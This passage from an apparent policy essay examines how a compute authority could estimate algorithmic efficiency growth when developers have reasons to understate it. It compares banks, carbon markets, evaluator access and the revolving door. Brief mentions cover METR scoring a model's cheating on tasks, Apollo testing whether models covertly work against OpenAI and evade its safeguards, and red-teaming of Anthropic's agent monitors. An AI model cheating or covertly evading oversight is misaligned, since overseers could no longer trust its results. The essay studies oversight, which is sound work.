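To measure efficiency growth, a developer might train small models with its new methods until one matched the score of last year's best model, which took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A match at about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would mean sixfold growth, and a match at 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP only threefold growth. The developer could choose, in its own favour, how and when to test the models, which version to test and how to score the answers.

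Capability scores depend partly on elicitation, the effort that goes into getting a model to show its full ability. A model may fail a programming problem on a single attempt but solve it when it has a search tool, a place to run code and ten tries. A developer that tests its new models with a plain prompt therefore gets a lower score, and so a lower estimate of efficiency growth, than one that spends a month looking for the best set-up. The plain test is easy to defend because it costs less and is easier to repeat.

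The developer can also choose which checkpoint, or saved copy of a model in development, to test. A model often improves a great deal after the main training run, when the developer fine-tunes it and gives it tools. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these later changes can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute as the main run. If the authority receives the checkpoint from just after the main run, it could miss a gain larger than the disputed difference between threefold and sixfold growth. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only the main run toward compute thresholds, because fine-tuning happens many times and is impractical to re-measure. That is sensible for measuring compute, but a capability test at the same point would miss much of the capability users eventually get.

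The choice of scoring method can matter just as much, even when nobody has a motive to distort the result. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave the horizon as 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating by the model. METR published all three figures and did not consider them robust. A developer reporting to the authority could choose the scoring rule that gives 11.3 hours, explain the choice in a paragraph and submit only that figure.

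A developer can also influence the measurement more subtly, through timing. If the authority measures every December, a developer can wait until January to use a new method in any model the authority will see, so that the gain counts towards the following year. Or the developer can finish its tests in the autumn, when the newest methods still work badly.

In some cases, a developer uses its own models to measure capability. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. A compute authority would want such a figure because AI-led research might speed up the growth of efficiency. Anthropic disclosed that it had used its own models to make the ratings. The figure may still be accurate, but an outsider who wanted to check it would need the internal records of the work and a rater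 other than Anthropic's models.

Von Knebel, in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, counts both sharing evidence selectively and flooding a regulator with more information than it can review as forms of information capture. The two tactics work well together. A developer could send the authority four thousand pages on genuine experiments, with the sixty most important pages covering experiments run with weak elicitation.

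Understating capability can distort a only so much, because a is a growth factor. If a developer understates its models' ability by the same proportion every year, the understatement cancels out. For example, testing with a plain prompt in both years still shows roughly the true improvement. A delay of one month every year also cancels out after the first year. To make sixfold growth look like a tripling for three years in a row, a developer would have to hide a factor of 2 in the first year, 4 in the second and 8 in the third. By then, it would be hard to reconcile the models it sold to customers with the ones it described to the authority.

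The formula uses a forecast, though, which gives a developer more room to argue for a low estimate. It can admit that efficiency grew sixfold last year but argue that this won't happen again because the easy improvements are used up. It could repeat this argument every year, and it would be plausible each time and eventually true.

### Reports that tighten next year's cap

An authority would naturally base its forecast on recent results, which gives developers another reason to report less. Bhaskar (2014) traces the problem to discussions of Soviet planning. If a factory met or exceeded its target, the planners raised the target for later years, so a manager who did well this year faced a harder job afterwards. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled the manager's decision over several periods as a trade-off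 between the reward for good results now and the higher targets that follow.

Suppose the authority sets next year's a equal to the efficiency growth that developers report this year. A developer has tripled its efficiency by ordinary means and has also found a trick that doubles it again. If it reports the trick, the authority sets a to 6 and the cap stays at 10²⁶ FLOP. If it doesn't report the trick, the authority sets a to 3, the cap rises to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the developer can use the trick in a run twice as large.

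A Soviet manager who held back actually produced less. Similarly, if a developer leaves the trick unused, capability grows more slowly, which is what the authority wanted. But a developer could save up several tricks and use them all in one run after the authority had set a generous cap. The resulting jump in capability would be larger and less expected than steady growth would have been.

The evidence on how much people respond to ratchets is mixed. *The Ratchet Effect*, an article in *Management Science*, tested the theory on high-level managers using nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019. The theory predicts that managers who do well will find their next targets harder to reach. The results went against this prediction, more clearly at firms that could credibly commit for the long term. Presumably, managers work hard if they trust their employer not to use good results against them.

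An authority could make a similar promise by fixing the allowance for perhaps three years and ignoring any advances reported in between. Until the next review approached, developers would lose little by disclosing new methods. However, a three-year allowance based on a wrong estimate would produce the eightfold overshoot in the running example. More frequent reviews limit the damage from an error, but they also give developers more reason to conceal new methods, which makes errors more likely.

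### Banks that estimated their own risk

No regulator has yet used AI developers' figures to set a compute cap, but bank supervisors have used banks' own figures in a similar way for years. Banks have to hold capital to absorb losses, and they would generally rather hold less of it. A reform in Germany let banks calculate the requirement from their own models of how likely borrowers were to default. The lower the estimated risk, the less capital a bank needed, just as a lower estimate of efficiency growth would allow a developer a larger training run.

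Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the results with data on individual loans. Supervisors approved the banks' models for one group of loans at a time, so the researchers could compare loans under the new system with loans still under the old one. Banks systematically underestimated default rates on loans under the new system, by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. For example, if a bank expected 1.5% of these loans to default, between 2% and 2.5% did. Loans made under the new system also had higher default rates and losses.

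Two further findings make it unlikely that ordinary forecasting mistakes produced these numbers. *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, a paper on the same reform, found no such error in estimates for loans under the traditional approach, where the bank's estimate did not affect how much capital it needed. A bad economy alone wouldn't explain the difference, since it would have hit both kinds of loan. Behn and colleagues also found that banks charged higher interest on the loans made under the new approach, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk and priced it in, but understated it to the supervisor.

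Supervisors certified the models one at a time and delayed approval until they were satisfied that a model was reliable, but in Germany this wasn't enough. A diligent compute authority would do roughly the same with a developer's method for measuring efficiency.

A compute authority would probably have a harder job than the German supervisors. Anyone with the data can eventually compare estimates of loan defaults with the defaults that occurred, but efficiency growth has no outcome that clear. If a developer forecast that efficiency would triple and the authority later suspected it had grown sixfold, they would still have to argue about which tests, checkpoints and scoring rules to use. On the other hand, there are thousands of loans and only a handful of frontier developers, so the authority could examine each forecast much more closely.

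### Carbon allowances based on industry data

The European Union's carbon market is a closer parallel in one respect, because regulators had to set a cap before they had good data. The scheme required power stations, steelworks and other large installations to hold an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted. For the trial period from 2005 to 2007, governments needed data on each installation's past emissions, which nobody had collected before. According to *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2006), governments relied largely on figures that industry submitted voluntarily and in a hurry. Since the allowances would depend on those figures, companies had an incentive to choose higher estimates wherever their emissions were uncertain.

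Traders believed that the cap was tight until countries began to publish verified emissions in late April 2006. The price of an allowance then fell from €29.20 on a Monday to €13.35 that Friday. By the end of October, data were available for 10,046 installations in 23 countries, which made up 88% of all installations and had received 96% of the allowances that governments gave directly to installations. They had allowances for 2,087.9 million tonnes for 2005 and emitted 2,006.6 million tonnes, leaving a surplus of 3.9%.

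Ellerman and Buchner warn against concluding from the surplus that industry had inflated its figures by about 4%, because installations can also have spare allowances if they cut their emissions or produced less than expected. They therefore looked at how the surplus was spread within each country. In Lithuania, only three installations were short of allowances and the total was about twice what the country needed, which is hard to explain without over-allocation. In the United Kingdom, emissions exceeded allowances by nearly 18%. Ellerman and Buchner found strong signs of over-allocation in countries that had issued about 29% of all allowances, and none in the rest. The possible excess came to roughly 100 million tonnes, or 5% of the European total.

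Later evidence was mixed. The 2008 version of Ellerman and Buchner's study added data for 2006 and put the surplus over the two years at about 3%. In *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS*, Anderson, Di Maria and Convery (2009) estimated what emissions would have been without the scheme. They found over-allocation and real cuts, along with some under-allocation and some inflated emissions.

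The distortion was therefore modest compared with the twofold error in the running example, although a 5% error is enough to undo a cap that requires a cut of only a few per cent. Ellerman and Buchner suggest that it was not worse because officials cross-checked the submissions against other information, which was often available, and because companies cared whether their competitors inflated their claims. The European Commission also made governments cut their plans by 290 million tonnes over the three years, or nearly 100 million a year, which is about as much as the possible excess that remained.

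Even so, the poor starting data made it hard to judge whether the scheme had worked. Emissions in 2005 were 3.4% below the baseline that industry had reported, although the economy had grown by almost 6% since 2002. Companies could have cut their emissions, or the baseline could have been too high. A compute authority could face the same problem. If developers overstated how much compute their models needed in the first year, later progress would look fast. If they understated progress after that, the cap would appear to have slowed research. The authority couldn't tell from the developers' figures alone whether its policy was working in either case.

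### Whether the truth would come out anyway

An optimist can reply that the authority has sources other than developers, and that developers often have reasons to be open. The cheap talk model is pessimistic because it assumes that nobody can prove anything and that lies have no consequences. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk as one end of a continuum. At the other end, the sender can withhold information but cannot lie, because the receiver can verify whatever the sender says.

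If developers can prove their figures, the authority has reason to suspect those that stay silent. Suppose that the law makes the authority assume sixfold growth in efficiency unless someone proves otherwise, as the previous section suggested. A developer that can prove threefold or fourfold growth will do so, because either figure gives it a larger cap than sixfold would. Only developers with sixfold growth have any reason to stay silent, so in theory the authority can learn every developer's figure without having to demand it.

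A developer can prove that it ran an experiment much more easily than it can prove that it ran no others. It can show the authority genuine records in which efficiency tripled. If the authority sees no records of sixfold growth, it can't tell whether there are none or the developer didn't hand them over. Full disclosure follows only if the authority knows what evidence a developer ought to have, which is part of what the authority is trying to find out.

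Liability would help deter outright lies. If executives faced large fines for false reports, few would write 3 when their own files showed 6. But a developer that accurately reports the result of a half-hearted test hasn't made a false statement. An inaccurate forecast is also hard to punish unless an internal document shows that the company expected something else. The law could require developers to report the best result they know of, whatever the method. This seems worth doing, though a developer could then avoid looking for better results. Penalties also work only if somebody can detect the offence, which usually requires independent testing.

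Developers also talk to investors and customers, who want to hear that progress is fast. A company that tells the authority that efficiency has only tripled may not want to tell shareholders the same. Wolitzky notes that a sender with opposite biases towards two audiences may have to be truthful if both hear the same message. If the authority published every developer's efficiency estimate, a low figure would cost the developer something in the market. However, investors care about revenue and how a company compares with its rivals, and if all developers reported a tripling, none would look slow. A large allowance is also good news for shareholders, who might understand why the official figure was low.

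That leaves the rivals, who know the technology as well as the reporting developer does. In the carbon market, rivals seem to have kept each other somewhat honest. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision-maker who consults two informed but biased experts one after the other. Consulting both always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, but the second expert adds nothing useful if they are biased in the same direction. Two developers that both want a larger run are biased in the same direction, and adding more developers that want the same thing would not obviously help.

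The authority might try to get honest reports by threatening to impose the tightest possible cap if developers' reports disagreed. In theory, this can work, because a developer that expects its rival to tell the truth will tell it too. But published estimates range from 3 to 60, so honest reports would also disagree, and the authority would keep punishing developers for using different methods. Developers that both wanted a loose cap could also avoid the punishment by agreeing beforehand to report 3.

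Some developers will sometimes oppose a looser cap. If developers A and B from the previous section both face a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, it holds A back but leaves B, whose largest run used 10²⁵ FLOP, plenty of room to catch up. B has good reason to tell the authority that efficiency is growing sixfold and that the ceiling should not rise. It may even have evidence, from its own experiments or from people it has hired away from A. The authority should value B's testimony highly, even though B is as self-interested as A.

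But B's help would be temporary. As B approached the ceiling, or began to plan a run that the ceiling would forbid, it would want what A wants. If each developer's allowance were based on its past compute, B's interests would change even sooner, because a low estimate of efficiency growth would immediately raise its own limit. The authority would lose its best source of contrary evidence just when the cap had begun to bind on everyone.

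## Testing and measuring in-house

Once the cap constrains every developer and no rival has a reason to argue for a tighter one, the authority needs its own figures. It can get some, mainly about hardware, without relying on anyone's goodwill.

### Counting chips and power

Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40% of that capacity. A 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP then needs about 29,000 chips. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, the site draws about 40 megawatts continuously. The electricity company can see this load, the chip maker knows where it shipped the chips, and if the developer rents them, a cloud company has the bills. A law could require all three to report to the authority, even if the developer objected.

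The body would have few companies to ask for information. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. The board also describes a system in which developers notify a government before a large run, and cloud providers check for that notice before they supply the computing power. A developer could try to avoid these checks by renting chips in a country outside the system.

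From these records, the authority can work out the most that a developer could have computed, but not what it did compute. The developer could have used the same 29,000 chips to answer customers' questions for the 100 days. Engineers could fit existing data centres with tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the links between chips, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that these would not show what the chips were computing. Experts disagree about whether hardware could ever certify the computation securely enough for rival states to rely on the result. At one extreme, they estimate that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and at the other, that it is impossible. So if a developer owns 100,000 chips and reports a training run on 29,000 of them, the authority needs the developer's own records to find out what the other 71,000 were doing.

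An authority can learn even less from hardware records about *a*, the growth in algorithmic efficiency. In November 2026 METR published a study of how fast research was speeding up at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's models had been improving on a combined benchmark index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so an authority that monitored only chips would have missed the speed-up. METR thought that most of it probably came from using AI in the research.

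If the pace of progress doubles, *a* could have much more than doubled. Suppose, for simplicity, that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to the index. If compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year and efficiency by a factor of 3, effective compute grows by a factor of 13.5. For the index to rise twice as fast, effective compute would have to grow by a factor of 13.5 × 13.5, or about 182, a year. With compute still growing by a factor of 4.5, efficiency would have to grow by a factor of about 40. With a target E of 6, the authority's allowance would fall from 2 to 0.15.

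METR's figure may overstate the real improvement because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. But METR could not have produced the estimate from outside Anthropic. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an earlier figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October 2026.

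### Kinds of access

The most limited help a developer can give an evaluator is to answer questions. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it sent the company an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). For a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

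A reviewer who only asks questions can still find a bad argument. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. But such a reviewer can't tell what the answers leave out.

Running its own tests on unreleased models would help the authority more, because it could then do the elicitation itself, with full effort. It would have to keep its questions secret, because a developer that has seen them can train a model to do well or badly on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot at Google in which, according to the company's researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Some recent chips can keep both the questions and the model secret. The developer and the tester agree on a program, and neither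 learns anything about the other's model or questions except the final score.

A test of this kind measures only the model that the authority was given. The developer may have a better model, or a later checkpoint of the same one, that it has not disclosed.

To find that out, the authority would need internal records like those METR saw in its eleven-week study of Anthropic. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, lists what METR had access to, including past data on algorithmic efficiency, training compute by type of work, scores for unreleased models and about 15 interviews with key staff. An authority would need nearly the same information to estimate *a*.

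Even so, Anthropic withheld some relevant information that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded certain topics. METR also depended on two Anthropic researchers who gathered data, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. METR believed they were the company's best-informed people on the subject. An authority in the same position would get excellent help from employees of a company whose next training run depended on the authority's findings.

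Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, don't have to know in advance which document to request. They might hear in a meeting that a team has doubled the efficiency of its training method, months before anyone writes it up. AI Futures Project treats working inside the company as a step above having only an employee-level laptop. It also mentions network taps, devices that would let an auditor directly check how a developer divides its compute but could expose customers' data if installed carelessly.

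Employee-like access also lets an evaluator attack a developer's systems to find weaknesses. In early 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities. However, an evaluator who spends every day with a developer's researchers is also the most likely to adopt their views, which is Kwak's worry about cultural capture.

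### What government testers have now

The US Commerce Department's testing centre, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is the closest thing to an in-house laboratory that an American compute authority could inherit, but it is in poor condition. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, has no permanent head after losing two directors in 2026, and has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Congress began asking for an explanation in August.

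Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that this could lead the centre to soften its findings in deference to the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. Outsiders would struggle to notice if the White House used a similar informal reporting line to influence a compute authority's efficiency estimate.

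CAISSI also has little power to make companies show it anything. It works through voluntary agreements, which by May 2026 covered Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). CAISSI describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Hatheway accepts that its security tests may be rigorous but does not consider them independent of industry influence.

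Checking a developer's efficiency claim at full scale could cost more than twice CAISSI's annual budget. To check a claim that efficiency has grown sixfold since a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the authority might want to repeat the developer's comparison with its own run of about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On the chip figures above, and at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, that run would cost about $23 million. Smaller experiments are cheaper, but then the authority has to argue about whether the gains persist at full scale.

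The UK's AI Security Institute is much better funded. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of the institute's, which implies that the institute gets roughly $80 million a year, enough for three such experiments if it did nothing else. But it still has no right of access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both bodies as voluntary, so in principle the British testers could also lose their access if a developer changed its mind.

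The European Commission's AI Office has legal powers that the other two lack. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. If a developer's documents don't settle whether it complies, the office can evaluate the model, demand access to its interface or source code, and appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information.

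An authority that wanted to estimate *a* would need more than this, because the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and Anthropic's most informative models in 2026 were ones it had not released to anyone. The AI Office also buys some of its expertise. METR has a contract to advise the Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems, and receives funding from the UK institute. Governments and developers therefore draw on some of the same few specialists.

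### Evaluators chosen by the companies

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Both commitments are voluntary, and so far each company has chosen its own evaluators.

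Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic, which will pay for Accenture's work, acknowledges that nobody has yet settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding.

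OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. The table summarises the terms set out in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may ask for redactions |
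| METR | Misbehaviour by the model in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward | One run; narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for such misbehaviour | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers |

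The blogger considers all four evaluators credible and their work valuable, but doesn't think they have employee-level access. They cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and the company limits which staff they can talk to. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the first purpose in Amodei's pledge. They also wouldn't tell a compute authority how fast efficiency is growing.

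The publication terms restrict the evaluators more than the company, though they give the evaluators some protection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

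METR's study of Anthropic, which was separate from the embedded evaluators' work, shows how much a developer can remove under such terms. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose only that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. METR said readers had to trust its judgment more than they ideally should.

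Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. A compute authority would share this reasonable concern, since publishing a new training method could speed up the efficiency gains that the authority was trying to offset. The concern is a reason to keep the evidence from rivals, but an authority with a legal right to the records could still read all of them and decide what to publish.

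The Associated Press notes that the companies can also limit evaluators' access or end these arrangements. Amodei compared his proposal to regulators' practice of placing supervisors inside banks, but a bank can't remove those supervisors.

### Whether METR is independent

METR has become the main target of people who doubt the whole arrangement. Townhall quotes David Sacks calling it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

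The claim about staff has some support. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* reports that METR employs several former researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including one who had just arrived from Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its people have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the standards for financial auditors.

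The claim about investors is harder to assess. Kevin Bass alleges on Substack that Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps fund two philanthropies, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the allegation without verifying it, and also reported that the head of Coefficient Giving had denied receiving the shares. METR's incomplete public list of supporters includes neither organisation, but it does include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which according to Townhall directs the donations of another Anthropic investor, Jaan Tallinn.

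METR's published rules are meant to keep out the AI companies' own money. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers, or donations made at their direction. The rules do not stop an investor in a developer from giving. METR promises to disclose any conflicts it cannot remove. It does use a significant number of free tokens from the companies to run their models. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, and in the six months to mid-August 2026 it raised about $71 million in commitments, seven times CAISSI's yearly budget.

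METR's record is better evidence of its independence than its list of donors, but not all of that record shows independence. A captured evaluator could also have published the finding that Anthropic's research had roughly doubled in speed, even just before the company's stock market debut. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and Anthropic's chief executive had been arguing for weeks that progress was too fast. A captured evaluator would have been much less likely to find Anthropic's risk report inadequate or to report vulnerabilities in the company's monitoring.

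So there is little sign that METR has bent its findings to suit Anthropic. Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it, is stronger. If METR expected to lose its access after a harsh report, it would have a reason to write a milder one, even without ties to anybody's investors. A compute authority could remove most of this pressure by choosing the evaluators itself and legally requiring developers to give them access. An Illinois law goes only part of the way. According to MINT Research, from 2028 it will require frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to undergo independent audits and publish summaries, but the developers will commission the audits themselves.

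### How likely detection has to be

A legal duty works only if breaking it costs more than it earns. Suppose that a developer gains G by secretly exceeding its cap, and that with probability p the authority catches it and imposes a fine F. If the developer cares only about money, its expected profit from cheating is G − p × F. The fine deters it only if

**p × F > G**

The EU's AI Act sets the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion. If the company stands to gain $1 billion from an oversized training run, the chance of detection must be more than two in three for the expected fine to exceed the gain. If the chance is one in two, the expected fine is $750 million, and the company still gains $250 million on average by cheating.

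If the gain is more than $1.5 billion, this fine cannot deter the developer even if detection is certain. A few months' lead over rivals could plausibly be worth that much. The authority could raise the fine, or it could forbid the developer to use the model, which would take away the gain. With such a ban, the developer would keep G only if it escaped detection, so cheating would pay only if (1 − p) × G were greater than p × F. For a gain of $1 billion, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 67% to 40%. For a gain of $3 billion, where the fine alone could not deter cheating, the chance needed is 67%.

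Using several independent ways to catch a developer raises p more than using any one of them. Suppose hardware records and the authority's own tests would each expose a given violation 30% of the time. The chance that both miss it is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so p is 51%, which is still below two in three.

Employees could make up the difference. If 50 people know about the violation and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is a 39% chance that at least one will, which raises p to 70%. If legal protection doubles each person's chance to 2%, p rises to 82%. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protection as one of four ways to verify what developers do. AI Futures Project thinks that, if penalties are harsh enough, interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough to check how a company divides its compute.

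These numbers are invented, and the real ones depend on how safe employees feel. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, this kind of fear lowers p. A law creating a compute authority would therefore have to let employees give the authority confidential technical information, and protect those who talk to its evaluators as well as those who make formal complaints.

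A developer can also reduce the number of people who know. If only five do, then even if each has a 2% chance of speaking up, the chance that any of them does is below 10%, and p drops to 56%. Five people would struggle to hide the use of 29,000 chips, but they might well keep a new training method secret. Fines are also a weaker tool for training methods, because a developer that reports a half-hearted test has broken no rule, and the authority would have to run a better test itself.

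### When the tests go out of date

The authority would have to keep replacing its own tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and just asked them a user's question. Models now carry out long tasks on their own. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that earlier methods would check only whether an AI agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake it made while booking. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex.

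Old tests would lead a compute authority to underestimate gains in efficiency. Suppose last year's best model scored 95% on the authority's tests and this year's scores 97%. The new model may be far more capable, but scores can't rise much above 95%. The authority would conclude that efficiency had hardly grown, set *a* too low and allow a larger training run than it otherwise would. Developers wouldn't have to do anything to cause this error, except perhaps oppose spending on new tests.

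To write harder tests in time, the authority would have to know what the next models can do before they are released, and only the developers can show it. Even with good access, forming a stable view takes time. During its eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR changed its mind several times about what might slow progress, each time because it received more detailed information, and it still wasn't confident in its answer at the end.

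## Hiring staff from frontier laboratories

To write harder tests and notice which experiments are missing from a developer's records, the authority would need staff who have trained frontier models. Most people with that experience have worked for developers.

Suppose a researcher leaves developer A and joins the authority, where she helps to estimate how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing. If she still owns $2 million of A's shares, and a low estimate would loosen the cap and raise their value by 5%, she stands to gain $100,000 from it. Even if she has sold the shares, she may still believe what her old colleagues believe and hear their side of disputes when she sees them socially. She may also hope to work for a developer again and avoid annoying potential employers. But the same hope could make her stricter, because if developers hire for skill, she can demonstrate hers by finding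 an efficiency gain that everyone else missed.

Rules about a recruit's shares in her former laboratory do not address her friendships there, and neither problem has much to do with where she works next. Most of the research is about that next job, and its findings conflict.

### Patent examiners and their future employers

The best evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where many examiners leave after a few years for law firms that file patent applications for inventors. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked about 1.02 million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. They found that examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to their future employers, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points.

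To rule out the possibility that those firms filed better applications, Tabakovic and Wollmann allowed for each firm's usual success rate. They also compared each examiner's decisions across firms, in case the examiners who left were generous to everyone. Examiners couldn't pick out the easy cases, because the office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist unit.

Examiners were also lenient toward other firms near their eventual employer, which suggests that they wanted to stay on good terms with several possible employers. The leniency was weaker in years when firms hired few examiners. Examiners who later left for law firms also favoured firms near the university they had attended, while those who stayed did not. The additional patents seem to have been of lower quality, since patents granted to an examiner's future employer received 21% to 27% fewer citations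 on average.

An unspoken understanding would produce the same pattern as an explicit deal. A supervisor has to review the decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this review as mostly a rubber stamp.

A bias of this size would be hard to spot in an efficiency estimate, because published estimates run from 3 to 60. If staff understated a true growth factor of 6 by 12.6%, they would report about 5.2. With a target E of 6, the growth allowance would then be about 1.14 instead of 1, and after three years the cap would be about 50% too high. The bias at a compute authority could be larger or smaller than at the patent office.

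### Lawyers and bank supervisors who left

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American securities markets, seem to have behaved differently. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% later left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

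SEC lawyers who left for firms that defend clients against the agency had been tougher in enforcement, the opposite of what we would expect if the prospect of a job made them lenient. A move from the middle of the range of specialisation in SEC work to the 75th percentile was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. Abler lawyers may both win more and get better job offers, but the result held after allowing for differences in ability.

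On some measures, however, lawyers bound for specialist firms were more lenient if they worked near senior officials in Washington or if their new firm already employed many former SEC lawyers. This would make sense if those firms valued contacts more than courtroom skill.

deHaan and colleagues also looked at lawyers who had joined the SEC from private firms. Across 195 pairings of a lawyer and a case, their results were no different from their colleagues'. This is mildly reassuring about people who come from industry. However, a defence lawyer has served many clients and is used to arguing whichever side she is on. An AI researcher may have spent years at one company because she believed in what it was doing.

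*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses more than 35,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators to study when regulators leave. More of them moved to the private sector when enforcement was strict. If regulators traded leniency for jobs, fewer should have moved at those times. One explanation is that strict enforcement makes banks want people who know the rules.

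This gives regulators a different bad incentive, to make rules complicated so that their knowledge is worth more. Staff at a compute authority could similarly come to favour a way of measuring efficiency that only they can explain. Lucca and colleagues admit that their test is somewhat naïve, because total flows of workers can't show whether a particular supervisor went easy on a particular bank.

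### Why the studies disagree

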